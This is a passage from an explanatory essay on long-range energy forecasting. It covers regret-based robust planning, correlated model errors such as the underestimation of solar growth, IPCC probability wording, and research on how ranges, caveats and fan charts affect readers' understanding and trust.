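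Someone still has to judge which futures are plausible. To count Safety Valve's failures, Lempert and colleagues started with 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because the 2050 population fell outside a range they considered plausible. That was probably reasonable, and they published the range, so a reader who disagrees can see what to change.

A more serious problem is that one far-fetched future can determine the choice if the ministry always picks the plan with the smallest worst regret. The future in which Safety Valve did worst had Southern leaders who cared nothing about human health while epidemics devastated the population. Lempert and colleagues took their regret measure from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had himself acknowledged that this rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. He also noted that it can be undemocratic, since a view counts equally whether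 one person holds it or a thousand do.

The usual remedy is to count the futures in which a plan's regret is acceptably small, instead of looking only at the worst future. If the ministry can accept a regret of 15 billion, the staged plan passes in three of the four futures and each of the others passes in two. At 5 billion, the staged plan passes in only one, while each of the others still passes in two. The ranking now depends on the threshold instead of the extreme cases, so the ministry should set the threshold before it sees the results.

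Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the analyst adds a plan to build nothing and import electricity, which would cost 100, 190, 170 and 60 in the four futures. Nobody would choose this plan, because its worst regret is 85. But it is the cheapest if demand collapses, so it raises the staged plan's regret in that future from 30 to 40. The gas-heavy plan, whose worst regret stays at 35, now ranks first, although neither plan's costs have changed. This weakness is built into the measure, but the analyst can limit the damage by printing the costs next to the regrets and leaving out plans that nobody would seriously adopt.

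Finally, regret does not account for how likely each future is. Suppose the ministry gave cheap fuel a 20% chance, expensive fuel 40%, cheap storage 40%, and a collapse in demand no chance. The renewables-heavy plan would then have an average regret of 6 billion and the staged plan 9 billion. Choosing the staged plan would mean paying 3 billion more, on average, for protection against a bad result.

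Lempert and colleagues consider likelihood last, when they calculate how probable the bad futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice. Suppose that cheap fuel, expensive fuel and cheap storage are equally likely. The gas-heavy plan then beats the staged plan on average only if the chance of collapsing demand is above about 31%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is below 31%.

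The best alternative becomes preferable to Safety Valve only if each of the 51 bad futures is nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the bad futures a combined probability of a little under one in five. The calculation still assumes that the bad futures are all as likely as one another, and likewise the good ones, but it reduces the remaining judgment about probability to a single number that a minister can consider.

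### Plans with dates and triggers

A plan can also state in advance when and how it will change. If demand in the invented country is on course for 150 terawatt-hours in 2060, it should reach about 113 in 2036. Suppose the staged plan includes a review in 2036, and the government cancels the second stage if demand has averaged less than 105 over the previous three years. The review and the cancellable contracts add 2 billion to the cost in most futures, but if demand collapses, the plan costs 85 billion instead of 100 billion. Its regrets in the four futures become 17, 7, 12 and 15. Its largest regret is now about half that of the gas-heavy plan, which gives the staged plan a clear lead again.

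The cost limit in Safety Valve was a trigger of this kind. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) describe how water planners took a similar approach in a Colorado River Basin study involving seven American states. Analysts calculated the best set of measures for each of many futures and noted which measures recurred. The resulting strategies begin with measures worth having in most futures and add others depending on which future arrives.

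Triggers have their own problems. A recession in 2034 could set off the ministry's trigger just before demand recovers. Investors may ask for higher returns if a government can cancel half the programme. Lempert and colleagues also note that decision makers sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice. A promise to "review the situation in the 2030s" doesn't commit anyone to act, so the plan has to specify the year, measurement, threshold and action.

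The trigger must also leave enough time to act. A grid connection can take ten years, so a ministry that may need one by 2046 has to decide by 2036, before demand has risen, using early signs such as applications from new factories and sales of heat pumps.

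## Does agreement between models show that a conclusion is sound?

The ministry's analyst compared the three plans in one model. Suppose two other institutes run their own models, and all three models indicate that the country can do without new gas plants. How much this agreement should raise the ministry's confidence depends on whether the models could have been wrong independently of one another.

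Suppose three models each answer such questions correctly four times in five, and the analyst starts with even odds. If the models' errors are independent, each model that agrees multiplies the odds by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so agreement among all three brings the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if all three teams took the future price of batteries from the same table, and the answer depends on that price, the models are right or wrong together, so the second and third add no evidence and the probability stays at 80%, where it was after the first.

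Most real cases lie somewhere between. If the errors of *n* models are equally large and have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the average of their results is as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, nine models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

Models can share errors through their structure, their data or their authors. Many climate-economy models, which simulate energy, the economy and emissions together, are built around the same kind of cost-minimising energy model, according to Ruiz Manuel and colleagues. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, notes that modellers often calibrate the IPCC's scenarios to the IEA's, so agreement between the two about coal in 2050 may reflect a single estimate. Modellers also read each other's papers and form the same sense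 of what is reasonable. Elder and colleagues warn that comparing models does not reveal a bias common to the whole field. Comparison projects usually give every model the same inputs, which exposes differences in structure but hides disagreement about the inputs.

### The missed growth of solar power

Solar power is probably the clearest case in which many models agreed and were wrong. The figures below come from Creutzig, from Way and colleagues, from the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* and from Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. The 2025 outcomes come from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

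| Source of the projection | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA scenarios for 1998 to 2010 | Capacity grows by 16% to 32% a year | 38% a year on average |
| Greenpeace scenarios, 2007 to 2010 | Growth slows to 24% to 32% a year | Growth stayed faster |
| IEA outlook of 2010 | 294 gigawatts installed in 2030 | About 2,800 gigawatts by the end of 2025 |
| Nine climate-economy modelling teams, for 2010 to 2020 | Investment cost falls by 2.6% a year on average | 15% a year |
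| IEA outlook of 2018 | Roughly 100 gigawatts added each year for two decades | More than 600 gigawatts added in 2025 |

The cost of solar power fell by about 80% in that decade. None of the nine teams' scenarios showed it falling by even 6% a year, so an analyst who judged likelihood by counting scenarios would have been almost certain that it would fall by less than half.

Greenpeace supported solar power and had very different sympathies from the IEA, yet it also expected solar growth to slow too soon. A difference in sympathies was therefore not enough to prevent the error.

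Koomey, who also co-wrote the review of the 1970s forecasts, describes how the IEA repeated its error. Each new outlook started from the latest, higher level of yearly solar installations and assumed that level would stay flat. He points out that this contradicts what the industry knows about costs, which have fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had roughly 400 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2017. Adding 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years would multiply that by six, which is about two and a half doublings, and would cut costs roughly in half. At half the price, people would probably buy more panels each year.

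### What the models had in common

Way and colleagues trace much of the error to limits that modellers set by hand. A cost-minimising model with perfect foresight accounts for the fact that building solar panels now makes later panels cheaper. Without limits, it may install panels faster than factories could make them, so modellers cap the rate of growth or set a cost floor. Some cap is sensible, but modellers had little evidence for its level, and every such limit pushes the result towards less solar power at a higher cost. A simple 2010 forecast using Wright's law came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models.

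One of these limits can also mask the effect of another. Koomey recalls that around 2000 he and his colleagues found three layers of limits in the EIA's model, which together kept wind power out even with a high carbon tax. An analyst who removed only one layer would have seen little change and might have concluded that the result was robust.

Creutzig adds other shared simplifications. Modellers represented climate policy as a single carbon price, although Germany's guaranteed payments and California's quotas drove much of solar power's early growth. They also assumed that people always choose the cheapest option, although some householders willingly paid extra for rooftop panels. When he and his colleagues put recent costs and faster learning into one established climate-economy model, solar power supplied 30% to 50% of the world's electricity in 2050, depending on how low the model let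 costs fall. An earlier comparison of scenarios that kept warming below 2°C had put the share at about 5% to 17%. The two studies differ in other ways, but changing the assumptions in one model evidently affected the result more than the differences among many models did.

### Were these forecasts at all?

The IEA defends its long-term scenarios as projections under stated policies, which later changed. This explains part of the error. China's target for solar power in 2020 was 1.8 gigawatts in 2008 and had risen to 105 gigawatts by the end of 2016, according to *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, an IEA article that followed the 2018 outlook. A projection based on the laws of 2008 could not have included that increase.

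But the agency also publishes five-year outlooks that it does call forecasts, and those were too low as well. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, analysed the 2016 edition and found that the outlooks consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, although it had risen every year for a decade. The defence also fails for costs. Way and colleagues plotted scenarios against actual solar costs, and even those with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation had projected costs that were far too high.

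A more recent scenario that assumed very strong policy had a similar problem. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer write in pv magazine that yearly solar installations in the IEA's 2022 route to net zero peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040. Jäger-Waldau (2026), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, counts 697 gigawatts of new panels in 2025. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because he counts the panels' rated output, whereas energy models usually count what the equipment can deliver to the grid. At the ratio of 1.4 that he uses for China's targets, the panels added in 2025 would deliver about 500 gigawatts, which is already about three-quarters of the scenario's 2040 peak.

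The IEA is again forecasting roughly flat solar installations. In the Current Policies scenario of its 2025 outlook, they average 540 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to pv magazine. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency's newest forecast is for 3,600 gigawatts of additions worldwide between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 a year if both end years count. The IEA may be right this time, since market forecasts for 2026 range from a decline to modest growth, according to Jäger-Waldau, and solar power cannot grow exponentially forever. The IEA's past errors are a reason to ask it why growth should stop now, but they don't show that growth will continue.

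### Too much faith in carbon capture

Creutzig found that modellers made the opposite mistake with some of solar power's competitors, assuming cost reductions that were too optimistic. One example is carbon capture and storage, which takes carbon dioxide from a chimney and buries it. Modelled routes to low emissions have relied heavily on this technology. Oil companies have used it commercially for about fifty years to push more oil out of old fields, yet Way and colleagues report that its costs have not declined.

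Carbon capture may look attractive partly because of how the models work. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues explain that, near a model's final year, the distortion that favours gas plants over wind farms also favours fitting carbon capture to existing plants. Such models also represent pipelines and public acceptance only partially. A shared structure can therefore make solar power look too expensive and carbon capture too attractive, and adding another model of the same kind would reinforce both errors. The evidence of error is less direct for carbon capture than for solar power, because flat costs in the past don't prove that costs will stay flat.

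### Using a model for diagnosis

Elder and colleagues propose that analysts stop asking energy models what will happen and use them to work out how the energy system behaves. They separate four kinds of statement that an analyst might make after a model run, with an invented example about a policy that protects investors in onshore wind from risk:

| Kind | Question | Statement about onshore wind |
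|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened? | With the policy switched on, the model built 20% to 50% more |
| Predictive | What will happen? | The policy would raise capacity by 20% to 50% |
| Prescriptive | What should we do? | Governments should adopt the policy |
| Diagnostic | How does it work? | Less risk means lower interest rates, which make wind farms a better investment |

The descriptive statement is true but concerns only the model. Elder and colleagues regard predictions from such models as inherently unreliable and argue that no model can justify telling a society what it should do. That leaves the diagnostic statement, which people can check without the model. A banker can say whether lenders charge less when a government carries the risk. The effect on cost can then be calculated, as it was for the invented country's solar farm.

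The first of the three steps in their method is to explore uncertainty. Nobody can cover every combination of drivers, so the analyst looks for where a result stops holding. Elder and colleagues praise a 2018 study by Sepulveda and others, who ran 912 cases with extreme but plausible inputs. In all of them, low-carbon plants that can run at any time, such as nuclear plants, reduced the cost of a clean electricity system.

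The analyst then examines the model until they can explain the result in real-world terms. In a 2025 study by Cano Renteria, Schwartz and Jenkins, nuclear plants became more valuable when they could store heat. The researchers first found that these plants displaced wind farms, batteries and gas, but this described the model's output without explaining it. Looking at the model hour by hour, they found that a plant with stored heat and an oversized turbine can save its energy for the hours of highest demand. Cheap solar power then covers the middle of the day, and the system needs fewer batteries.

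The analyst should then try to disprove the explanation. Elder and colleagues suggest testing whether the result comes from a bug, from the analyst's choice of data, or from choosing one of several reasonable ways to represent the system. The analyst should also ask whether the result is an artefact with no real-world mechanism behind it, and whether another explanation would fit equally well.

The third step is to communicate the explanation together with its limits. Elder and colleagues compare a modeller to someone who presses a red button, sees that each press adds one to a number on a screen, and on the way out notices a long row of other rooms with other buttons. If someone else is about to press the red button five to seven times, the modeller can say that the presses will probably add five to seven, but not what the final number will be.

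### Can an explanation be wrong too?

The IEA gave a good real-world explanation when it defended its solar projections. Solar panels all produce at midday, so as their share grows, each additional midday kilowatt-hour is worth less. The agency calculated that this would make solar power in India less competitive after 2030 even if panels kept getting cheaper. It also pointed to onshore wind, where yearly installations dropped from 65 gigawatts in 2015 to 44 in 2017 even though costs had fallen. It concluded that without stronger policy, the solar market "may stagnate or decline".

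The article also calculated the result of continued growth of 27% a year, to show how implausible such growth was. Starting from 97 gigawatts in 2017, that rate gives about 656 in 2025, and the actual figure was over 600. Wind installations also recovered, reaching a record of about 160 gigawatts.

The midday problem is real, and the IEA's conclusion did depend on policy. But we can know that a mechanism exists without knowing how strong it is or when it will start to matter. Storage has also become cheaper. Jäger-Waldau cites an estimate that moving 30% of a solar plant's daily output to other hours now adds $22 per megawatt-hour. Readers who understood the explanation could at least see that cheap batteries would weaken it, which they could not have learned from a bare projection of 100 gigawatts a year.

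A second objection is that ministries need quantities. A finance minister can't work out how much money to set aside from "Protecting investors makes wind power cheaper", and a grid company can't work out how large a cable to order. Elder and colleagues accept that decision makers often want direct recommendations quickly, and they call their own principles idealistic. They also know of no study, including their own, that follows all three steps. They seem to dismiss prediction too strongly, since cost forecasts with error ranges have done reasonably well in tests up to twenty years ahead. A sensible ministry would take the direction of an effect from the explanation and estimate its size from past errors, with a wide range.

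Asking teams to explain their models' results provides information that counting how many models agree does not. If someone had asked the nine teams in 2011 why solar costs would fall so slowly, some would have had to answer that they had set a minimum cost in their models. Hearing this from several teams would have exposed the shared assumption. Explanations also help when models agree for different reasons. Compatible reasons give the conclusion more support, but if the reasons contradict each other, at least one model reached the conclusion by accident.

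### Sorting a model's findings

An analyst can sort most findings with five questions:

1. *Can someone explain the result without mentioning the model?* If not, it should count as an artefact until someone can.
2. *Does it survive changes to settings that the modeller guessed or chose for convenience*, such as the final year or the highest permitted growth rate? If it disappears, it is an artefact. The flat line for solar power may well have been one.
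3. *Does it hold under extreme but plausible prices, demand and policies?* If it holds only under some of them, it is a scenario-bound result, and the analyst should state the conditions in the same sentence. A solar share of 50% in 2050 is scenario-bound because it requires a low cost floor.
4. *Do models with different structures, data and authors reach it for compatible reasons?* If they do, and it has passed the first three questions, it is a robust conclusion within the range tested. If only one model has produced it, the analyst should say so.
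5. *What evidence would show that the explanation is wrong, and has anyone looked for it?* A conclusion that nobody has tried to refute should stay provisional, however many models agree.

One study can produce findings of different kinds. In the onshore wind example, the claim that lower risk makes wind farms cheaper could pass all five questions, but the 20% to 50% figure would probably fail the third.

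## Which words, numbers and charts make uncertainty clear to readers?

Suppose a ministry's planned power line is worth building only if the chance that demand will exceed 170 terawatt-hours in 2060 is above 20%. The ministry's analyst writes that such demand is "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale means any probability from 0 to 33%. Even a minister who knows the scale can't tell from the word whether to build the line. A minister who doesn't know the scale knows even less about what the analyst meant. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take an "unlikely" event to have a 5% chance, and others a 50% chance.

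### Putting the number next to the word

In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how about 10,000 people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's words for probability. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. In one sentence, the IPCC called it "very likely" that heatwaves and heavy rain would become more frequent, which means a probability of over 90% on its scale. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the great majority took it to mean around 70%. People guessed too high for low probabilities, so their answers at both ends of the scale were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

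Some participants saw the numerical range beside each word. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 40% of people who saw the numbers read the terms as the IPCC intended, compared with 27% of those who didn't. For the most extreme terms, the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings. The numbers take little space and are useful, but three in five people who saw them still gave an answer that didn't match the range. One of the researchers thought that people's opinions had influenced their answers. A reader who distrusts climate scientists may well understand "over 90%" and still write down 70%.

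Budescu (2016) later proposed letting IPCC authors print a narrower range than the official one, such as "likely (65%–75%)", where the evidence allows it. The ministry's analyst could leave out words like "likely" and write "between 7% and 36%, depending on the method".

"Unlikely" and "a small probability" can both describe a 10% chance, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, and "a small probability" to the possibility that it will. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for improbable outcomes. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue against this practice in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. The choice of wording matters most for outcomes that are improbable but disastrous.

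All of this probably also applies to forecasts of the 2060s, because the experiments measured what people understand by a word, and many of the test sentences were about the future climate.

### Confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. *Confidence* describes how much support a finding has. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence has no numerical value. *Likelihood* is a probability, with a fixed vocabulary:

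| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should use a likelihood term only when they have high or very high confidence and can quantify the probability from statistics, models or expert judgement. If they know only the direction of a change, they should state it and their confidence in it. If they know its rough size or a range, they should give that. If the processes are not well understood, authors should assign no confidence level and explain what the outcome depends on.

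Under these rules, the ministry's analyst could say with high confidence that electric heating will add to demand. The 95% range of 75 to 295 terawatt-hours would probably not qualify for a likelihood term, because it is extrapolated from tests at much shorter horizons. The scheme is good at preventing false precision but much less helpful to a minister who still has to decide about the power line.

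IPCC authors sometimes combine their likelihood and confidence scales, as in "likely (medium confidence)". In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked experts who had written for the IPCC what such phrases meant. The experts gave a wider range of probabilities for the same likelihood term when it came with medium confidence than with high confidence, and their ranges only partly agreed with the IPCC's guidance. If people who write the reports mix the two scales, other readers probably will too.

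*Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) examined three special reports that followed the fifth assessment. It notes that the IPCC had not updated the scheme since 2010, although critics had found it inconsistently applied and the distinctions between its scales unclear. The sixth assessment also used the 2010 note, and the IPCC does not appear to have published a replacement for the seventh.

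Others think the language is too timid. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the terms in the fifth assessment's volume on physical science and found that the average confidence was medium and the average likelihood only "likely" or "unlikely". They call this tone "remarkably conservative" and attribute it to the IPCC's own recommendations, the complexity of the research and political pressure. We can't tell from the count alone that the IPCC's authors were too cautious. That would require checking whether events they called "likely" happen much more often than they implied.

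### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often worry that readers will stop believing them if they admit doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. One group read only a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read instead that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

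| Average trust | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments and expressed the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 and 0.21, respectively. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website were given different versions of a real article about unemployment. The range made them see the figure as less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

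Adding the word "estimated" to a number did not change how certain readers thought it was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a number, readers' sense of its uncertainty hardly changed. Readers noticed the range but couldn't tell whether it was wide, so an analyst has to tell them.

The caveat in these tests, "somewhat higher or lower", was very vague, so they don't show that words must do worse than numbers. A sentence explaining why the figure might be wrong could do better. Stating uncertainty did not significantly raise trust in any of the five experiments, so they don't support the claim that being open about uncertainty increases readers' trust.

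The experiments covered facts about the past and present, in one country. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results in an international sample of 10,519 people during the pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021). In a follow-up, they used projected Covid-19 figures, and a numerical range again made little difference to trust. These projections are only slightly closer to long-range forecasts, because the actual figures would be known quite soon.

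### How people misread charts

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its maps to show where the centre of a storm may go. It sets the width from its own forecast errors over the previous five years, so that the centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) studied how people in Florida understood the cone during the 2004 season. Some took its edge for the limit of danger, although the centre can leave the cone and a storm does damage far from its centre. Others looked only at the line down the middle. When Hurricane Charley approached, the line pointed towards Tampa. The storm came ashore further south, which surprised many people there even though the place was well inside the cone.

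A hurricane forecast cone widens because errors grow with time, but the widening can look like a growing storm. In experiments by Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), people who saw a cone were more likely to believe the hurricane would grow. Showing a set of possible tracks instead reduced this mistake but introduced another. People expected more damage to an oil rig if a track crossed it than if it lay between tracks, even though the tracks were only a sample. Similarly, readers of a chart of simulated demand paths to 2060 might give too much weight to 280 terawatt-hours in 2055 because one path happened to touch it.

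Animated charts can make uncertainty clearer by showing possible outcomes one at a time, so viewers cannot fix on a single line. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found that people who watched such animations judged how often one quantity would exceed another more accurately than people who saw error bars. Animation could suit a comparison of two plans' costs, but it can't be used in a printed report.

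Even researchers misread error bars. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked 473 published researchers to move two averages until their difference was just statistically significant. Many were far off, and many did not distinguish between bars showing a 95% confidence interval and bars showing one standard error, which are only about half as long. Members of the public can make a more basic mistake. When Savelli and Joslyn (2013) drew a range around a forecast of the day's highest temperature, some people read the bottom of the range as the night-time low. A reader could similarly mistake the ends of a range from 75 to 295 terawatt-hours for demand in summer and winter.

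A *fan chart* shows a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands that widen into the future. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh*, compared it with five other ways of presenting an inflation forecast, using 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The forecasts ran three periods ahead, and participants earned money for correct answers. The results for the public were:

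| Format | Identified the most likely value | Answered correctly about the chance of a given range |
|---|---|---|
| Central line only | 80% | 0% |
| Fan chart with 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 50% |
| Single 99% band | 81% | 17% |
| Dots, one for each forecaster | 78% | 1% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer dial | 86% | 42% |

For the line and the dots, the correct answer was that the chart didn't give enough information, but most people named a probability. Half of them thought the plain line showed little uncertainty, although it gave no information about uncertainty. They also tended to read close agreement among the dots as near-certainty about inflation. An analyst makes the same mistake by treating the spread of published scenarios as an error range.

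The fan chart is the best all-round choice on this evidence, since people also found it easier to read than anything except the plain line. But half the public could not read a probability from it. If the ministry cares about one threshold, such as 170 terawatt-hours, the analyst should print the chance of exceeding it rather than expect readers to work it out from the shading.

### The Bank of England and its fan charts

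The Bank of England pioneered the fan chart in 1996, and critics have often called it confusing, according to a Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets. The fan covered 90% of the outcomes that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee considered possible. Its width was based partly on past forecast errors, and the committee then used its judgement to adjust the shape. For example, it would stretch the upper half if it thought inflation was more likely to turn out high.

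In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his April 2024 report, he objected that the Bank's fan charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't tell readers more directly, and attracted little public attention. He concluded that the charts "should be eliminated", as City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform* reports. He wanted the Bank to publish more scenarios and put less emphasis on its central forecast. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of his recommendations.

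Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, explained that the Bank would keep the charts "for now" but base their widths only on past errors. The committee would describe any lopsided risks in words instead of skewing the fan. This answers part of Bernanke's objection, since the shading no longer mixes statistics with opinion. Millard (2026) reached a similar position after studying the fan charts of another British forecaster, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. He found that they had captured past errors imperfectly, but he still thought fans based on such errors were useful, and he saw no convincing way to calculate a skew.

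Then the war in the Middle East made energy prices very hard to predict. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* of April 2026 set out three scenarios, with no central forecast to put a fan around. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, recalls only one similar recent case, in May 2020. The *Monetary Policy Report* of July 2026 again included a central projection, alongside two scenarios that the Bank said did not reflect the full distribution of risks. BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) describes how other central banks have also been adding scenarios to their fan charts.

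Taylor, who sits on the committee, defends the fan chart as a reminder that a single forecast can easily be wrong. He blames its poor reputation mainly on the central forecasts and skews the Bank put into it. He argues that scenarios cannot supply a baseline probability distribution. The IEA's oil scenarios lacked one, so investors had to guess how likely each was.

McMahon and colleagues, one of whom works at the Bank, offer evidence that supports him. In their second experiment, 1,600 people predicted inflation, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan, and then learned that the forecast had missed. Before the miss, people who had seen the line stayed slightly closer to the bank's forecast. Afterwards, both groups moved away from it, but those who had seen the fan moved much less. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to an insurance policy for the forecaster's reputation.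 The public also underestimated uncertainty throughout, and a fan covering 90% of outcomes corrected this better than one covering 70%.

This protection may be weaker in practice. The experimenters generated inflation from a known model, so their 90% fan did contain 90% of outcomes, but no fan for 2060 has that guarantee. They also didn't test scenarios, so their results don't show whether scenarios, which Bernanke prefers, work better or worse than the fan chart he wanted to abolish.

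### Incredible certitude, and the fear of hedging

The economist Charles Manski argued against single figures in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011). His main example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which tells Congress what a bill will cost. In March 2010 it estimated that the health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the law would change the behaviour of millions of patients, employers and insurers. The office declined to give yearly figures for the following decade because the uncertainty was too great. Manski found it hard to believe that uncertainty too small to mention in year ten could become overwhelming in year eleven.

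Manski also describes "dueling certitudes". In the 1990s, one research team found that treating cocaine users was the cheapest way to reduce consumption, while another favoured action against supply from abroad. Each team reached a definite answer by making strong assumptions that the other did not share, so policymakers could pick whichever answer they liked. Manski proposed that the budget office publish a low and a high figure for each bill, with a single number between them if the rules required one.

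Manski knew that officials often object to ranges. President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist who offered him one, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Some officials will also demand a single number for 2060, and if the analyst refuses, they may get one from somebody less careful. But weather research suggests that stating uncertainty can help. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people decide whether to treat roads against ice, and those who knew the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who had only a predicted temperature.

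The danger that opponents of a policy will exploit stated doubts is more serious. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) documents how a small group of scientists and their allies in industry used remaining uncertainties to delay action on tobacco, acid rain and global warming. Uncertainty can also cause delay when nobody exploits it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) gave groups of ten people money and told them that disaster would strike unless they jointly contributed enough to prevent it. Groups that knew how much was enough usually avoided the disaster, but those that knew only a range nearly always failed, because each member had less reason to contribute.

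But a forecaster could avoid that result only by pretending to know the threshold, and would be found out sooner or later. Uncertainty can also be a reason to act rather than wait. The ministry's power line is a bad investment if the analyst's narrowest range is right and a good one if the widest is, so greater uncertainty favours building it. Stating how the uncertainty affects the decision, as well as how large it is, makes it harder for anyone to use it as an excuse.

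### What changes at thirty years

Most of the evidence on trust and charts concerns the present or the near future. Van der Bles and colleagues used existing statistics, the road-ice experiment used overnight temperatures, hurricane tracks extend only a few days ahead, and McMahon's participants learned within minutes whether the forecast had been right. Readers of a forecast for 2060 will not learn that for decades, so the protection a fan chart offers after a wrong forecast may never matter, except when the ministry publishes a revision.

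The wide range of a long-range forecast may be less of a problem for readers' trust than it seems. One of van der Bles and colleagues' tests used a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, compared with about four times for a range from 75 to 295. Stating the range this way did not significantly lower trust in the number, but writing it as "±99,000" did.

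A bigger difference is that the range for 2060 is itself uncertain. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing how readers respond to this kind of doubt, in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. They showed a national sample of Americans a prediction of sea-level rise over the coming century. Adding a best and a worst case raised trust in the scientists and acceptance of the message. The gain disappeared when the text also admitted that nobody could quantify the full effects, because storm surges are unpredictable.

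The ministry's analyst has to make that admission, since part of the uncertainty about 2060 cannot be reduced and the range does not capture all of it. The loss of trust is not necessarily a failure of communication because, as Van der Bles and colleagues point out, people are right to rely less on a number when they learn that it is uncertain. A grid company that trusted the figure of 150 terawatt-hours completely would have no reason to plan for 250.

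## What should a forecast for the 2060s say about its own limits?

Most readers of a long-range forecast see only one sentence of it, copied into a news story or a spreadsheet, so anything they need to know about its limits has to be in that sentence or very close to it. Three official publishers each handle this differently: EIA, whose outlook runs to 2050; the UN Population Division, which projects populations to 2100; and the trustees of Social Security, the American public pension and disability scheme, who project its finances for the next 75 years.

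### How three official bodies word their limits

In the foreword to the 2026 outlook, EIA's administrator calls it a tool for analysing alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". The text adds that the baseline "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases". Like the IEA's disclaimer, these statements tell readers what the figures are not. But EIA gives no probability for any of its eleven cases, so a reader who heeds the warning has nothing to use instead of the baseline.

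The spread of EIA's cases is a poor measure of the forecast's uncertainty. In most of them, US oil production in 2050 is between 12.4 and 12.7 million barrels a day, but those cases share the same assumptions about geology and drilling technology. In the two that vary these assumptions, production is 6.4 and 18.7 million. Economic growth ranges from 1.2% to 2.2% a year across the cases, and the top of that range only equals the average for 2000 to 2025. EIA plans to model much higher and lower growth in future.

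EIA handles policy better. Synapse Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* points out that EIA's baseline includes a 2024 rule on power station emissions that the government had proposed to repeal in June 2025. EIA therefore also ran cases without the rule and reports both results together. Coal supplies less than 1% of electricity in 2050 with the rule and about 5% without it.

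The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a world population of 10.2 billion in 2100, with an 80% chance that the population peaks before then. The division simulated 2,000 futures for each country and used them to calculate 80% and 95% ranges. Its methodology report encourages readers to look at these ranges as well as the medium scenario, and acknowledges that they leave out uncertainty about the baseline population and the baseline rates of mortality and migration. But the division's two-page summary, which far more people will read, gives the population figures without any range.

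The division also tells readers that a decade ago it put the chance of a peak this century at only about 30%. The rise to 80% doesn't prove that the earlier figure was wrong. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many claims a 30% chance could later raise up to three-eighths of them (0.3 ÷ 0.8) to 80%. If more rose that far, more than 30% of the claims would come true. Still, a reader who sees how far the probability has moved will be less inclined to treat 80% as settled.

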